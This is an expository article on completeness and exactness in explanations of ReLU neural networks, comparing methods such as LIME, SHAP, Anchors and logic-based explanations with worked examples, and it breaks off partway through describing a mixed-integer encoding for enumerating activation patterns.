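# Completeness and Exactness in Explanations of Machine Learning Models

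## What completeness and exactness mean

An explanation of a machine learning model describes how the model turns inputs into outputs, in a form that a person can read. People ask for one when the model has too many parameters to follow directly. A bank may want to know which change in an applicant's record would have reversed a refusal, and an engineer may want to know whether a controller ever picks a certain setting. An explanation is complete over a set of inputs if it covers every input in the set, and exact if it attributes to the model only behaviour that the model has. Dethise and Canini, in *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks* (2024), present the two properties together and base a method for small neural networks on them.

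### Networks made of linear pieces

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, that function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For a given network input, a unit is on if it passes a positive result along and off if it outputs zero. The activation pattern of that input is the list of which units are on and which are off.

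Fix the pattern, and the network has no bends left in it. A unit that is on computes a weighted sum, a unit that is off contributes nothing, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. All inputs that share a pattern therefore get their outputs from one and the same linear function. That function is a linear piece of the network, and the whole network is a patchwork of such pieces. (Strictly the pieces are affine, since they include a constant term, but "linear" is the usual shorthand.)

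A network small enough to work through by hand has one input x, running from 0 to 1, and two ReLU units:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.3) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.6) − 0.1

One unit switches on at 0.3 and the other at 0.6, which gives three pieces:

- f(x) = −0.1 for x from 0 to 0.3, where both units are off;
- f(x) = 2x − 0.7 for x from 0.3 to 0.6, where only the unit with threshold 0.3 is on;
- f(x) = −3x + 2.3 for x from 0.6 to 1, where both are on.

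Two units could have four patterns, but the fourth is impossible because it would need an x both above 0.6 and below 0.3. The output stays at −0.1 until x = 0.3, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.6, and then falls to −0.7 at x = 1. Suppose the output is a score and the system accepts an input when the score is positive. The score crosses zero where 2x = 0.7 and again where 3x = 2.3, so the system accepts exactly the inputs between 0.35 and 23/30, or about 0.767.

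### Common ways of explaining a model

A function small enough to draw needs no explanation method. A model with dozens of input features and hundreds of units is too large to draw, and the methods in common use explain its output for only one input at a time. Many are feature attributions, which give each input feature a score for its effect on the output. Others use a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the original.

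*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which perturbs the input many times, records the model's outputs on the perturbed copies, and fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores each feature by its Shapley value, a quantity from cooperative game theory. This value is the change in the model's expected output when the feature becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed a method that searches for an if-then rule under which the model's prediction almost always stays the same, whatever the values of the other features.

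In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model. They therefore aim for the weaker goal of "local fidelity", meaning agreement with the model near one input. Their claim about complete faithfulness is nearly a theorem, given a definition of the term.

### The definition of Dethise and Canini

Dethise and Canini start from a ReLU network f and an analysis region R, the set of inputs for which someone wants an explanation. The user picks R by writing down linear inequalities on the features: this feature between 0 and 30, those two adding up to at most 3. The explanation is then a finite list of pairs. Each pair consists of a validity region A_k, which is a part of R, and a linear function h_k that describes the network there. In symbols the two properties are:

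- completeness: A_1 ∪ A_2 ∪ … ∪ A_K = R;
- exactness: h_k(x) = f(x) for every x in A_k, and for every k.

For the example network with R = [0, 1], the validity regions are [0, 0.3], [0.3, 0.6] and [0.6, 1], and the functions are the three pieces above. Later sections cover how to find the pairs when there are many units and how much computation the search takes. The equality in the exactness condition holds up to the search solver's numerical precision, which Dethise and Canini set at 10⁻⁸.

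The formal definition requires each input to fall under exactly one pair, but the inequalities that define the regions include their endpoints, so x = 0.3 belongs to two regions. This overlap is harmless because a ReLU network is continuous, and both pieces give −0.1 at that point.

More importantly, an explanation is complete only over R. Dethise and Canini often fix all but two features to produce a picture people can look at. The resulting map is complete over that two-dimensional slice of the input space, but it guarantees nothing about inputs where any other feature differs even slightly from its fixed value.

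Exactness also doesn't guarantee that a feature's weight equals its effect on the network over the feature's full range. The raw coefficients of h_k are hard to compare when one feature is in seconds and another in kilobits, so Dethise and Canini multiply each coefficient by the width of the range in which its feature can vary. The product is the amount by which h_k changes as the feature crosses its whole range, but h_k may describe the network on only part of that range. In the example, the middle piece has slope 2 and x has a range of width 1, so the weight is 2. However, f rises by only 0.6 on the stretch where the piece applies, and the highest and lowest values of f on [0, 1] differ by 1.2. The weight is correct for the piece, but not as the effect of x on the network over all of [0, 1].

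Dethise and Canini use the word "exact" somewhat loosely. When they set up the formalism, they explain it as "without approximation", which rules out both overapproximation and underapproximation. An overapproximation includes everything the model does and also some things it never does, while an underapproximation includes only real behaviour but leaves some out. They object to both in their introduction, because underapproximation can leave errors undetected and overapproximation can lead people to reject a sound model. When they later compare their method with others, however, the failure of exactness they name is overapproximation. This narrower sense is more useful for keeping completeness and exactness separate, because a description that leaves out real behaviour is already incomplete.

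### A more general form

Neither condition depends on linear pieces, and a looser formulation lets us compare methods that otherwise have little in common. The one below is for convenience and is not a definition from the literature.

Let G be the graph of the model on R, that is, the set of all pairs (x, f(x)) with x in R. Treat the explanation as a set E of input-output pairs too. If it gives a definite output for x, then E contains one pair for that x. If it gives only a range, E contains a pair for every output in the range, and if it is silent about x, E contains no pair for x at all. Then:

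- E is complete if for every x in R there is at least one y such that (x, y) is in E;
- E is exact if E ⊆ G.

Together the two conditions force E = G. Take any x in R. Completeness means that E contains some pair (x, y), and exactness means that this pair lies in G. The only pair in G with input x is (x, f(x)), so y = f(x). Every pair of G is therefore in E, and exactness already puts every pair of E in G, so the sets are equal. Conversely, E = G implies both conditions. An explanation with both properties thus determines the model's output on all of R, which makes the remark in the LIME paper nearly a theorem. Such an explanation must contain as much information about what the model does on R as the network's weights do, but it may be far easier to read, because three short formulas and their ranges can define the same function as a page of matrices.

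Either property is easy to achieve on its own. The empty set is exact, and the set of all inputs paired with all outputs is complete. Both are equally useless, because saying nothing about an input tells a person no more than allowing every output for it. Similarly, filling the gaps in an exact description with "any output is possible" makes it complete but no longer exact, and adds no information.

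### The four combinations

The example network shows what each combination looks like.

| Description of f on [0, 1] | Complete | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| The three linear pieces with their ranges | yes | yes |
| "If x is between 0.4 and 0.7, the system accepts" | no | yes |
| "The score is between −0.7 and 0.5" | yes | no |
| A straight line fitted to sampled scores near x = 0.6 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

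The rule about acceptance is a sufficient explanation, a condition on the input that guarantees the decision wherever it holds. It is exact because f is positive on the whole stretch from 0.4 to 0.7, and incomplete because it does not cover any other inputs, including some, such as 0.37, that the system also accepts. Exactness depends on which output is being explained, which here is the decision. As a description of the score, "positive" would be badly inexact because it allows any positive number. Choosing to explain the decision also makes it possible to treat ordinary classifiers. Many of them end in a softmax, a function that turns the final scores into probabilities. Softmax is not piecewise linear, so a list of linear pieces cannot reproduce the probabilities. But softmax preserves the order of the scores, and Dethise and Canini use this to give an exact account of which class wins.

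The interval bound is an overapproximation. It gives an answer for every input, and the range always contains the true score, but it also contains many scores that the network doesn't output for that input. At x = 0.1, for example, the bound allows 0.4, while the network outputs −0.1. No single interval that covers all inputs is tighter than −0.7 to 0.5. Computing ranges through the network one unit at a time takes less computation but gives a looser bound. ReLU(x − 0.3) lies between 0 and 0.7 and ReLU(x − 0.6) between 0 and 0.4, so this method places the score between −5·0.4 − 0.1 = −2.1 and 2·0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. The bound is looser because the method treats the units as independent. A score of 1.3 would require the unit with threshold 0.3 to receive x = 1 while the other received an x below 0.6, but both units receive the same x.

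We can fit the line to samples spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, weighted equally for simplicity. The least-squares line is then 0.55 − 0.5x. Its slope of −0.5 is halfway between 2 and −3, and the network does not have that slope anywhere. Within R, the line agrees with f only at x = 0.5 and x = 0.7. If extended over the whole of [0, 1], it is technically complete but wrong almost everywhere. LIME does not extend the line this way, but it does not define a validity region either, so there is no set of inputs on which to check completeness. Ribeiro and colleagues do note in the 2016 paper that one can estimate faithfulness on the perturbed samples and show the estimate to the user. This is a useful measure of fidelity, the degree to which explanation and model agree, but it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the sample. In the Anchors paper, they themselves complain that LIME's explanations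 show neither how faithful they are nor what their local region is.

Anchors partly fixes this. Each rule applies only where its conditions hold, so the conditions define its region. Within that region, the rule is exact up to a tolerance, meaning that the prediction must stay the same with probability at least τ (0.95 in the paper's examples) over a chosen distribution of perturbed inputs. Because the algorithm estimates that probability from samples, even this bound holds only with high probability. Suppose the inputs of the example network are uniform on [0, 1]. The rule "x between 0.36 and 0.78" then qualifies as an anchor for acceptance because the system accepts about 97% of the inputs it covers, although the rule is false for those above 0.767. Coverage, the paper's term for the share of inputs to which a rule applies, measures completeness by degree and is 0.42 here. Among rules that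 meet the threshold, the method prefers those with higher coverage.

SHAP is harder to classify. Lundberg and Lee require "local accuracy", meaning that the feature scores and a base value must add up to the model's output at the input being explained. For the example network at x = 0.5, again with uniform inputs, the base value is the average output, −0.01, the score of x is 0.31, and the sum is f(0.5) = 0.3. This gives one correct input-output pair, so the explanation is exact, but only at one point out of infinitely many. With several features, each score is an average over cases in which some features are unknown, and the analyst has to decide how to compute the model's output in those cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that the theorem behind SHAP singles out one set of scores only after that decision. Two analysts can therefore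 compute different scores for the same model and input without either making an arithmetic mistake, and the scores can be exact only relative to a quantity that the analyst has partly chosen. Lundberg and Lee add that exact computation is hard, and they mostly approximate the scores.

In work on classifiers, the logical connective in a rule marks the same distinctions. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, define a classification rule for a class c as a formula that is true of an input if and only if the network assigns the input to c. They call a formula that merely implies class c a space explanation. It is a sufficient condition, so every input that satisfies it is one the network assigns to c. "The system accepts if and only if x is between 0.35 and 23/30" is a classification rule, and it is complete and exact with regard to the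 decision. With "if" in place of "if and only if", it would leave open what the system decides outside that range. The reverse implication, "the system accepts only if x is above 0.3", is complete and inexact, because it rules out acceptance for every input up to 0.3 and allows both decisions for the rest.

Sufficient conditions for one and the same decision can differ enormously in how much they cover. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, give a ReLU network with three inputs, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden units:

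u = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃), v = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

The network predicts class 1 when u − 4v ≥ −u + 4v, or equivalently when u ≥ 4v. For the input (1, 1, 3), u = 5 and v = 0, so the class is 1. One sufficient explanation is that x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3. The class is then 1 whatever x₂ is, because x₂ would have to exceed 4 to make v nonzero. An explanation that covers more inputs lets x₁ range from 1 to 4 and x₃ from 3 to 4. The condition x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 covers still more, because it relates the two features instead of bounding each separately.

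All three conditions are exact. The condition with fixed values covers a line segment, which has no volume. The intervals cover 19% of the input cube, and x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 covers half of it. The network is small enough that its full classification rule can be worked out by hand. When v is on, u ≥ 4v becomes 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), or 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂, and when v is off that inequality holds anyway. So the network predicts class 1 if and only if 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂, which is true of about 91% of the cube. Even the broadest of the three sufficient conditions therefore misses more than two fifths of the inputs in the class, and this can't be seen from the condition alone.

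### Other meanings of completeness

At least four other uses of the word are in circulation, and some of them turn up in the same papers.

The most common definition of completeness comes from feature attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls an attribution complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at a baseline, such as an all-black image. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) also calls this property "efficiency", and SHAP's local accuracy is closely related. Integrated gradients, the method introduced in the 2017 paper, is complete by construction. It averages the slope of the network along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance. Between baseline 0 and input 1, the example network has slope 0 for 0.3 of the way, 2 for another 0.3 and −3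 for the last 0.4, so x gets a score of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, which equals f(1) − f(0). The attribution is complete, but the score does not show that the system accepts some inputs between 0 and 1.

A verifier is a program that proves or refutes a stated property of a network over a whole set of inputs. People who work on verification call a verifier complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. This meaning of "complete" can conflict with the one used for explanations. The bound of −2.1 to 1.3 is complete as an explanation because it gives every input an answer. But a verifier that has only this bound is incomplete, because it cannot confirm that the score never exceeds 0.6, although that is true.

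Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied how people use explanations in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, and borrowed two terms from formal logic. Soundness is "nothing but the truth", the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the underlying system. Completeness is "the whole truth", the extent to which the explanation covers all of that system. Soundness seems closely related to exactness, but both of their properties come in degrees and concern the system's workings as well as its outputs. A music recommender's explanation is less sound if it describes a simpler model than the one the recommender runs, and less complete if it shows only some of the listeners whose tastes the recommender drew on. A later section discusses their experiment with users, which varied the two properties separately.

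In *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of the field, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) use "completeness" to mean how accurately an explanation describes a system's operation. They count an explanation as more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. This combines exactness and completeness into one scale. At the top they place the disclosure of every parameter and mathematical operation in the network, which is complete and exact by any definition but which hardly anyone could read.

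## Arguments for and against requiring both properties

The main argument for requiring completeness and exactness together concerns the search for faults in a model. Someone looking for a fault usually wants to know whether any input in the analysis region produces a bad output. Depending on how an explanation departs from the model, it can establish only one of the two possible answers, either of them, or neither.

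### False alarms and missed faults

As before, let E be the explanation and G the graph of the model, both taken as sets of input-output pairs. If E is an overapproximation, it contains all of G, so finding no bad output in E proves that the model never produces one. A bad output in E may be a false alarm, because the model may never produce it. If E is an underapproximation, it lies inside G, so any bad output in E is real, but finding none does not rule out bad outputs for the inputs E leaves out.

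| Explanation | "No, there is no bad output" | "Yes, there is a bad output" |
|---|---|---|
| Overapproximation | proof | possible false alarm |
| Underapproximation | worthless | proof |
| Complete and exact | proof | proof |

Suppose an engineer needs the example network's score to stay at or below 1. The true range is −0.7 to 0.5, so the network meets this requirement. But the unit-by-unit bounds are −2.1 and 1.3, which cannot rule out a score above 1, and an engineer who relied on them would reject the network. The same bounds do prove that the score never exceeds 1.5.

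Now suppose that any positive score is a fault, and the engineer tries the inputs 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The scores are −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.7. All four are correct, but the engineer has missed the inputs from 0.35 to about 0.767, 42% of the range, where the score is positive. This is partly bad luck, since four random inputs would all miss a zone that wide only about 12% of the time. Narrow faults are much harder to hit. If a fault fills a share p of the region, it takes about 3/p random samples to have a 95% chance of hitting it. A fault confined to a tenth of the range of each of six features fills a millionth of the region, so the same chance takes about three million samples.

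An approximation can also predict a fault where there is none and miss one that exists. The linear piece at x = 0.5 is 2x − 0.7, which is exact from 0.3 to 0.6. Extended to x = 0.9, it predicts 1.1 where the model gives −0.4. If a fault is a score below −0.6, the extended line predicts one when x is under 0.05, but the model produces one when x is above about 0.967. An engineer who relied on the line to decide whether the fault can occur would correctly answer "yes", but would then look for it at the wrong end of the range. The line gives an output for every input, so it is complete in the weak sense of the previous section. A reliable "no" also requires that the outputs the explanation allows include the true one.

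These arguments do not prove that a single explanation must have both properties, because the engineer can use bounds and samples together. The bounds show that the score never exceeds 1.3, and the four samples show that it exceeds any threshold below −0.1. Dividing the region into parts narrows the gap between these values. Bounds computed separately on 0 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 1 have upper limits of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, which removes the false alarm about the threshold of 1. If the question is known in advance, the description therefore only has to be tight enough to answer it.

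The case for requiring both properties is stronger when nobody knows yet what to ask about the model. Dethise and Canini make this point about verifiers, which need every expectation stated as a formal property. They consider it impractical to state all of an expert's intuition that way, and they see explanations as a complement to verification that can suggest new properties to check. Someone who reads the three pieces of the example network will notice that it rejects high inputs as well as low ones, even if nobody had thought to ask.

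### The case for rigour

The most insistent advocates of guarantees come from automated reasoning, the field that builds programs for proving logical statements. Drawing on that field's experience with software and hardware, Marques-Silva (2024) argues in *Logic-Based Explainability* that people can trust machine learning in high-risk uses only if explanations are rigorously defined and are computed using rigorous procedures, with certification of the results as a further step. He thinks methods without such guarantees foster distrust where they were meant to build trust.

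Marques-Silva's preferred definition comes from a paper he wrote with Alexey Ignatiev and Nina Narodytska, *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2019). An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees a prediction, meaning that if those features keep their current values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the others take. The set must also be minimal, so removing any feature breaks the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if their values are free to change. Marques-Silva calls a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation.

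Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) use these definitions to test SHAP in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. Their example is a model with two features, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), the value of x₁ alone guarantees the output, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not.

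SHAP ranks them in the opposite order. With all four inputs equally likely, the average output is 3/4. Learning x₁ before x₂ raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and learning it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1. The two changes cancel, so x₁ gets a score of 0. Learning x₂ first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, and learning it second changes nothing, so x₂ gets 1/4. These scores are the exact Shapley values, so better sampling would not correct the ranking. Létoffé and colleagues build continuous models with the same defect, and they conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP.

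The example does not fully support that conclusion. The scores are correct averages, and x₂ does matter when x₁ = 0. Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading when they are zero for a relevant feature or nonzero for an irrelevant one, which assumes that the reader wants to know what guarantees the output. Many people want to know this, for instance when they dispute a decision, and even exact SHAP scores can mislead them. The scores are less of a problem for a reader who wants average effects.

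Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, instead represents a classifier by one rule per class, which he calls a class formula, and derives all other explanations from these formulas. In one of his examples, a decision tree answers "yes" for people under 18 with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, people aged 18 to 39 with a BMI of at least 27, and people aged 40 or over with a BMI of at least 25. Someone aged 42 with a BMI of 28 gets a "yes". From the class formula, Darwiche derives what he calls the general reason for this decision: the person is at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, or at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25. This is the weakest of the conditions that guarantee the decision and use only facts true of this person.

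Considering all the explanations of a decision helps to establish whether it is biased. Darwiche and Auguste Hirth, in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), define a sufficient reason as a minimal set of an input's characteristics that guarantees the decision. If at least one sufficient reason contains no protected features, such as gender, then changing those features alone would not have changed the decision. Showing that the decision did depend on them requires knowing that every sufficient reason includes a protected feature. In *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020), Darwiche gives the example of a decision about a man named Scott that has four sufficient reasons, each containing a protected feature. Examining only three of them would not have shown whether the decision was biased. Since a decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, Darwiche works with a single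 formula that combines them all.

Much of this work, however, supports exactness more than completeness. An abductive explanation is exact wherever it applies, but with continuous features it may apply only to a line segment. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues also accept a weaker check, in which the guarantee has to hold only for the inputs in a sample. They call the result rigorous, but that rigor covers only the sample. The example network rejects all four inputs tried earlier, so checking only those inputs would confirm that rejection needs no condition on x.

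### Whether a faithful explanation is just the model again

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the model and nobody would need the original. She also objects to unfaithful explanations. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and people who cannot tell which inputs those are have no reason to trust it. For high-stakes decisions, she wants a model that people can understand without a separate explanation.

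Rudin's premise is close to the earlier result that an explanation with both properties determines the model's outputs on R, though the explanation may be far easier to read than the model. The three pieces make the example network redundant on [0, 1], so an engineer who has them could discard the network, which is roughly what Rudin recommends. A larger network may have too many pieces for anyone to read. People then shrink R to a slice or a neighbourhood, where the explanation equals the model but cannot replace it anywhere else. Her argument is therefore stronger against explanations of the whole model than against explanations of a small region.

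Using a readable model does not remove the need for explanations either. Marques-Silva discusses proposals to treat such a model as its own explanation, which for a decision tree means giving the path of tests that the input followed. He reports that these paths can contain arbitrarily many redundant features. For example, suppose a lender approves anyone who has collateral or a high income, and its decision tree tests for collateral first. The path for an approved applicant without collateral is "no collateral, high income". High income alone was enough for approval, but a reader of the path might think that lacking collateral helped.

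### Correct explanations that nobody can use

Rudin doubts that a faithful explanation can be anything less than the model. Another objection is that faithful explanations are too easy to get. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that every network has at least one trivial explanation of any output, the record of the computation. (Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out, step by step, what happens inside a network.) In the example network at x = 0.5, the unit with threshold 0.3 outputs 0.2, the unit with threshold 0.6 outputs 0, and the network outputs 2·0.2 − 5·0 − 0.1 = 0.3. This record is a formal proof that f(0.5) = 0.3. For a network with a thousand hidden units, such a proof lists a thousand intermediate values, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that these records are typically neither concise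 nor illuminating.

Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, make the same point from an engineering perspective. They separate explanations that come from the decision process itself from rationalisations constructed afterwards. A printout of all weights and activations is an explanation of the first kind, but they consider it useless for all but the most trivial problems. Darwiche's own theory has a third version of this difficulty. If an explanation only has to be the weakest condition that guarantees a decision, it is the class formula, which is the same for everyone in the class. To explain the decision about the 42-year-old in particular, he has to require that the condition use only facts true of that person.

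These examples show that a good explanation needs more than completeness and exactness. It may still need both, since a short, readable explanation can be false. The practical question is how much of either property one has to give up for readability. Kolárik and colleagues describe this tension for sufficient explanations. A condition that covers more inputs tells people more about the classifier, but the algorithms that find the most general conditions usually return inequalities on weighted sums of features and give little control over their form.

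Ayonrinde and Jaburi also object from the opposite side, that matching the model's outputs asks too little. They want the steps of an explanation to match the network's internal steps. On [0, 1], the following network computes exactly the same function as the example network:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.3) − 5·ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(0.6 − x) + 2.9

At x = 0.5 all three of g's units are on, whereas the original has one unit on and one off. The list of three linear pieces is complete and exact for both networks, so we cannot use it to tell which one we have. The two networks give the same outputs on R, but at x = −1 the original outputs −0.1 and g outputs −5.1. People who expect inputs from outside R therefore have a reason to care about the mechanism, and they cannot learn it from any explanation of behaviour on R.

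In the same paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation of behaviour must either leave out large parts of the input space or lump different cases together, because there are too many inputs to list one by one. This does not hold in principle for ReLU networks, because a finite list of linear pieces can describe the network's output exactly for infinitely many inputs. It may still hold in practice when the list is too long to compute or read.

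### Simplifying on purpose

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, the philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) defends explanations that are strictly false. Critics say that a surrogate model gives only a rationalisation, because it works quite differently from the model it stands in for. Fleisher replies that scientific models often misrepresent their targets but still give genuine understanding, and he proposes treating surrogates as idealised models of this kind. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, but it still helps us understand why a sealed can bursts in a fire.

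This general defence of approximate explanations seems right to methodologists and engineers only if users know where the idealisation breaks down, as they usually do in physics. A physicist knows that the gas law fails at high pressure. The line 0.55 − 0.5x, fitted earlier to the example network between 0.4 and 0.8, comes with no such warning, but we can add one. The score on that interval is always within 0.25 of the line. This bound is an overapproximation, and it proves that the score never exceeds 0.6 there. With a guaranteed margin of error, a simplification gives reliable "no" answers again, and the false slope does little harm.

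How much an explanation can be simplified depends on what people want to do with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that guarantees about a safety-critical system may require a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may be enough for monitoring or steering a model. Sheh and Monteath think that when a service robot has surprised someone, an account the person will understand and accept may be better than the true one, provided that it fits the robot's behaviour well enough. But they consider it vital to know whether an explanation reflects the actual decision process when it is used to correct faults, predict critical systems or hold someone accountable. They acknowledge that the user may be unable to tell a true explanation from a merely plausible one. For example, an engineer who has to repair the robot may be given a plausible account written for a customer and not realise it.

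Even Marques-Silva, an advocate of rigour, accepts that abductive explanations can be much larger than people can take in. He describes two ways to relax them. A probabilistic explanation gives up some exactness by allowing the prediction to change with a probability below a set limit. A distance-restricted explanation stays exact but covers a smaller region around the given input. He also mentions the criticism that logical guarantees cover every combination of feature values, including impossible ones, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. An explanation may then have to include a feature only because of people who cannot exist. One remedy is to infer constraints on realistic inputs and require the guarantee only where they hold. In each case, the user can see what the explanation has given up, unlike with a fitted line without a margin.

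### The model and the world

An explanation can describe a model exactly even when the model is wrong about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that explaining a model's function is not enough to diagnose and correct models and data, make scientific discoveries, or decide where to intervene. It also calls for formal criteria of correctness and tests against known ground truth.

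An exact explanation of a model can still mislead readers about the data. Suppose a skin thermometer's reading x₁ is the sum of a patient's fever and the warmth of the room, and a second sensor x₂ measures the warmth of the room. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the fever perfectly, and an exact explanation gives x₂ a weight of −1. A reader might conclude that warm rooms protect against fever, although the two are unrelated in the data. The model uses x₂ only to remove the room's warmth from x₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, and even an exact explanation does not show that x₂ is one.

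Exactness helps to identify what is at fault when an explanation looks absurd. If the explanation is exact, either the model is odd or the reader has misunderstood it. If it is approximate, the explanation method may also be at fault, and an engineer may spend days repairing a model that had nothing wrong with it. An explanation is easy to compare with the right answer when that answer is known independently. Dethise and Canini trained a network on a function they had written themselves, and their explanations showed regions where the network gave more weight to a feature the function ignored than to one it used.

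An explanation can show where a model is wrong without showing why. Sheh and Monteath distinguish explanations of how a model uses its inputs from explanations of how training produced the model. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, the people in charge will also want to know how training led to the error, because that may suggest where else the system will make it. A list of linear pieces describes only the finished model, so a repair based on how the model was trained needs information about the training data that the list doesn't contain.

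### What institutions ask for

Public bodies have mostly asked for explanations that are true and understandable, and have said much less about coverage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021; NIST IR 8312) states that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, and that its intended users should be able to understand them. The explanation should correctly reflect why the system produced the output or how it works. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

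The report's principle of explanation accuracy, which requires explanations to be correct, is close to exactness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from the accuracy of the decision itself, so an explanation of a wrong decision can still be accurate. The last principle, knowledge limits, resembles the requirement that an explanation state the region where it holds, but it concerns where the system should operate. None of the four principles requires an explanation to cover every input in a region. They also allow the level of detail to vary by audience, so a simple explanation can satisfy them for a customer even if an engineer would need more.

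In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a customer's right to an explanation in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law entitles people in that position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Merely providing a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the responsible authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

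The Court thus rejected the trivial explanation as an answer to the customer, but still required the explanation to describe what the company actually did. It also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. In the example network, an applicant with x = 0.3 scores −0.1 and is refused. The exact pieces show that acceptance begins just above 0.35, whereas the fitted line gives a score of 0.4 at x = 0.3, which would imply that the system had already accepted her. Even the correct threshold can mislead on its own. An applicant who is told only that she needs more than 0.35, and returns with 0.9, is refused again because acceptance ends at about 0.767.

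## How complete and exact explanations are computed

Each activation pattern of a ReLU network has its own linear function, so finding every pattern that occurs in the analysis region R is enough to calculate all the linear pieces with ordinary algebra. Finding the patterns is the hard part, because a network with N ReLU units has 2^N conceivable patterns, and in practice most of them do not occur for any input. Dethise and Canini use a mathematical solver to find the patterns that do occur, then do the algebra.

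### Encoding the network

Dethise and Canini first simplify the network, for instance by merging consecutive linear operations into one. They then write it as a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software for such programs either finds values that satisfy all the equations and inequalities or proves that none exist.

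The bend in each ReLU unit is the only thing that keeps the network from being linear already. Dethise and Canini handle it with an encoding derived from one by Fischetti and Jo (2018), which uses three variables per unit. The variable y is the unit's output, s is the amount by which its weighted sum falls below zero, and z is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For a unit with weights W, constant b and inputs x, the constraints are:

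- Wx + b = y − s;
- y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0;
- if z = 1, then s = 0;
- if z = 0, then y = 0.

(Dethise and Canini write s with the opposite sign, which doesn't affect the method.) If the weighted sum is 0.2, the only solution is y = 0.2, s = 0 and z = 1. If it is −0.1, the only solution is y = 0, s = 0.1 and z = 0. Without the second line, a unit with a sum of −0.1 could also count as on, with an output of −0.1, and the solver would accept every pattern for every input.

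In a deeper network, the outputs y of one layer become the inputs x of the next. The inequalities that define R apply to the inputs of the first layer. For the example network with R = [0, 1], the whole program is:

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1;
- x − 0.3 = y₁ − s₁ and x − 0.6 = y₂ − s₂, with all four of these variables at least 0;
- f = 2y₁ − 5y₂ − 0.1;
- the two if-then rules for z₁ and the two for z₂.

The same approach works for any layer made of linear pieces. A convolutional layer, which applies one small set of weights at many positions of an image or a time series, only needs a different weight matrix. Leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, have two linear pieces, like ordinary ReLU units.

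### Finding every pattern

Each solution of the program contains an input from R together with its activation pattern. Once the solver has returned a pattern, Dethise and Canini block it, which means adding a constraint that rules it out, and run the solver again. One way to write such a constraint is to require that at least one z differ from its value in the pattern just found. On the example network, the search could go like this:

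| Run | Input found | Pattern (z₁, z₂) | Constraint that blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 0.5 | (1, 0) | (1 − z₁) + z₂ ≥ 1 |
| 2 | x = 0.1 | (0, 0) | z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1 |
| 3 | x = 0.9 | (1, 1) | (1 − z₁) + (1 − z₂) ≥ 1 |
| 4 | none | | |

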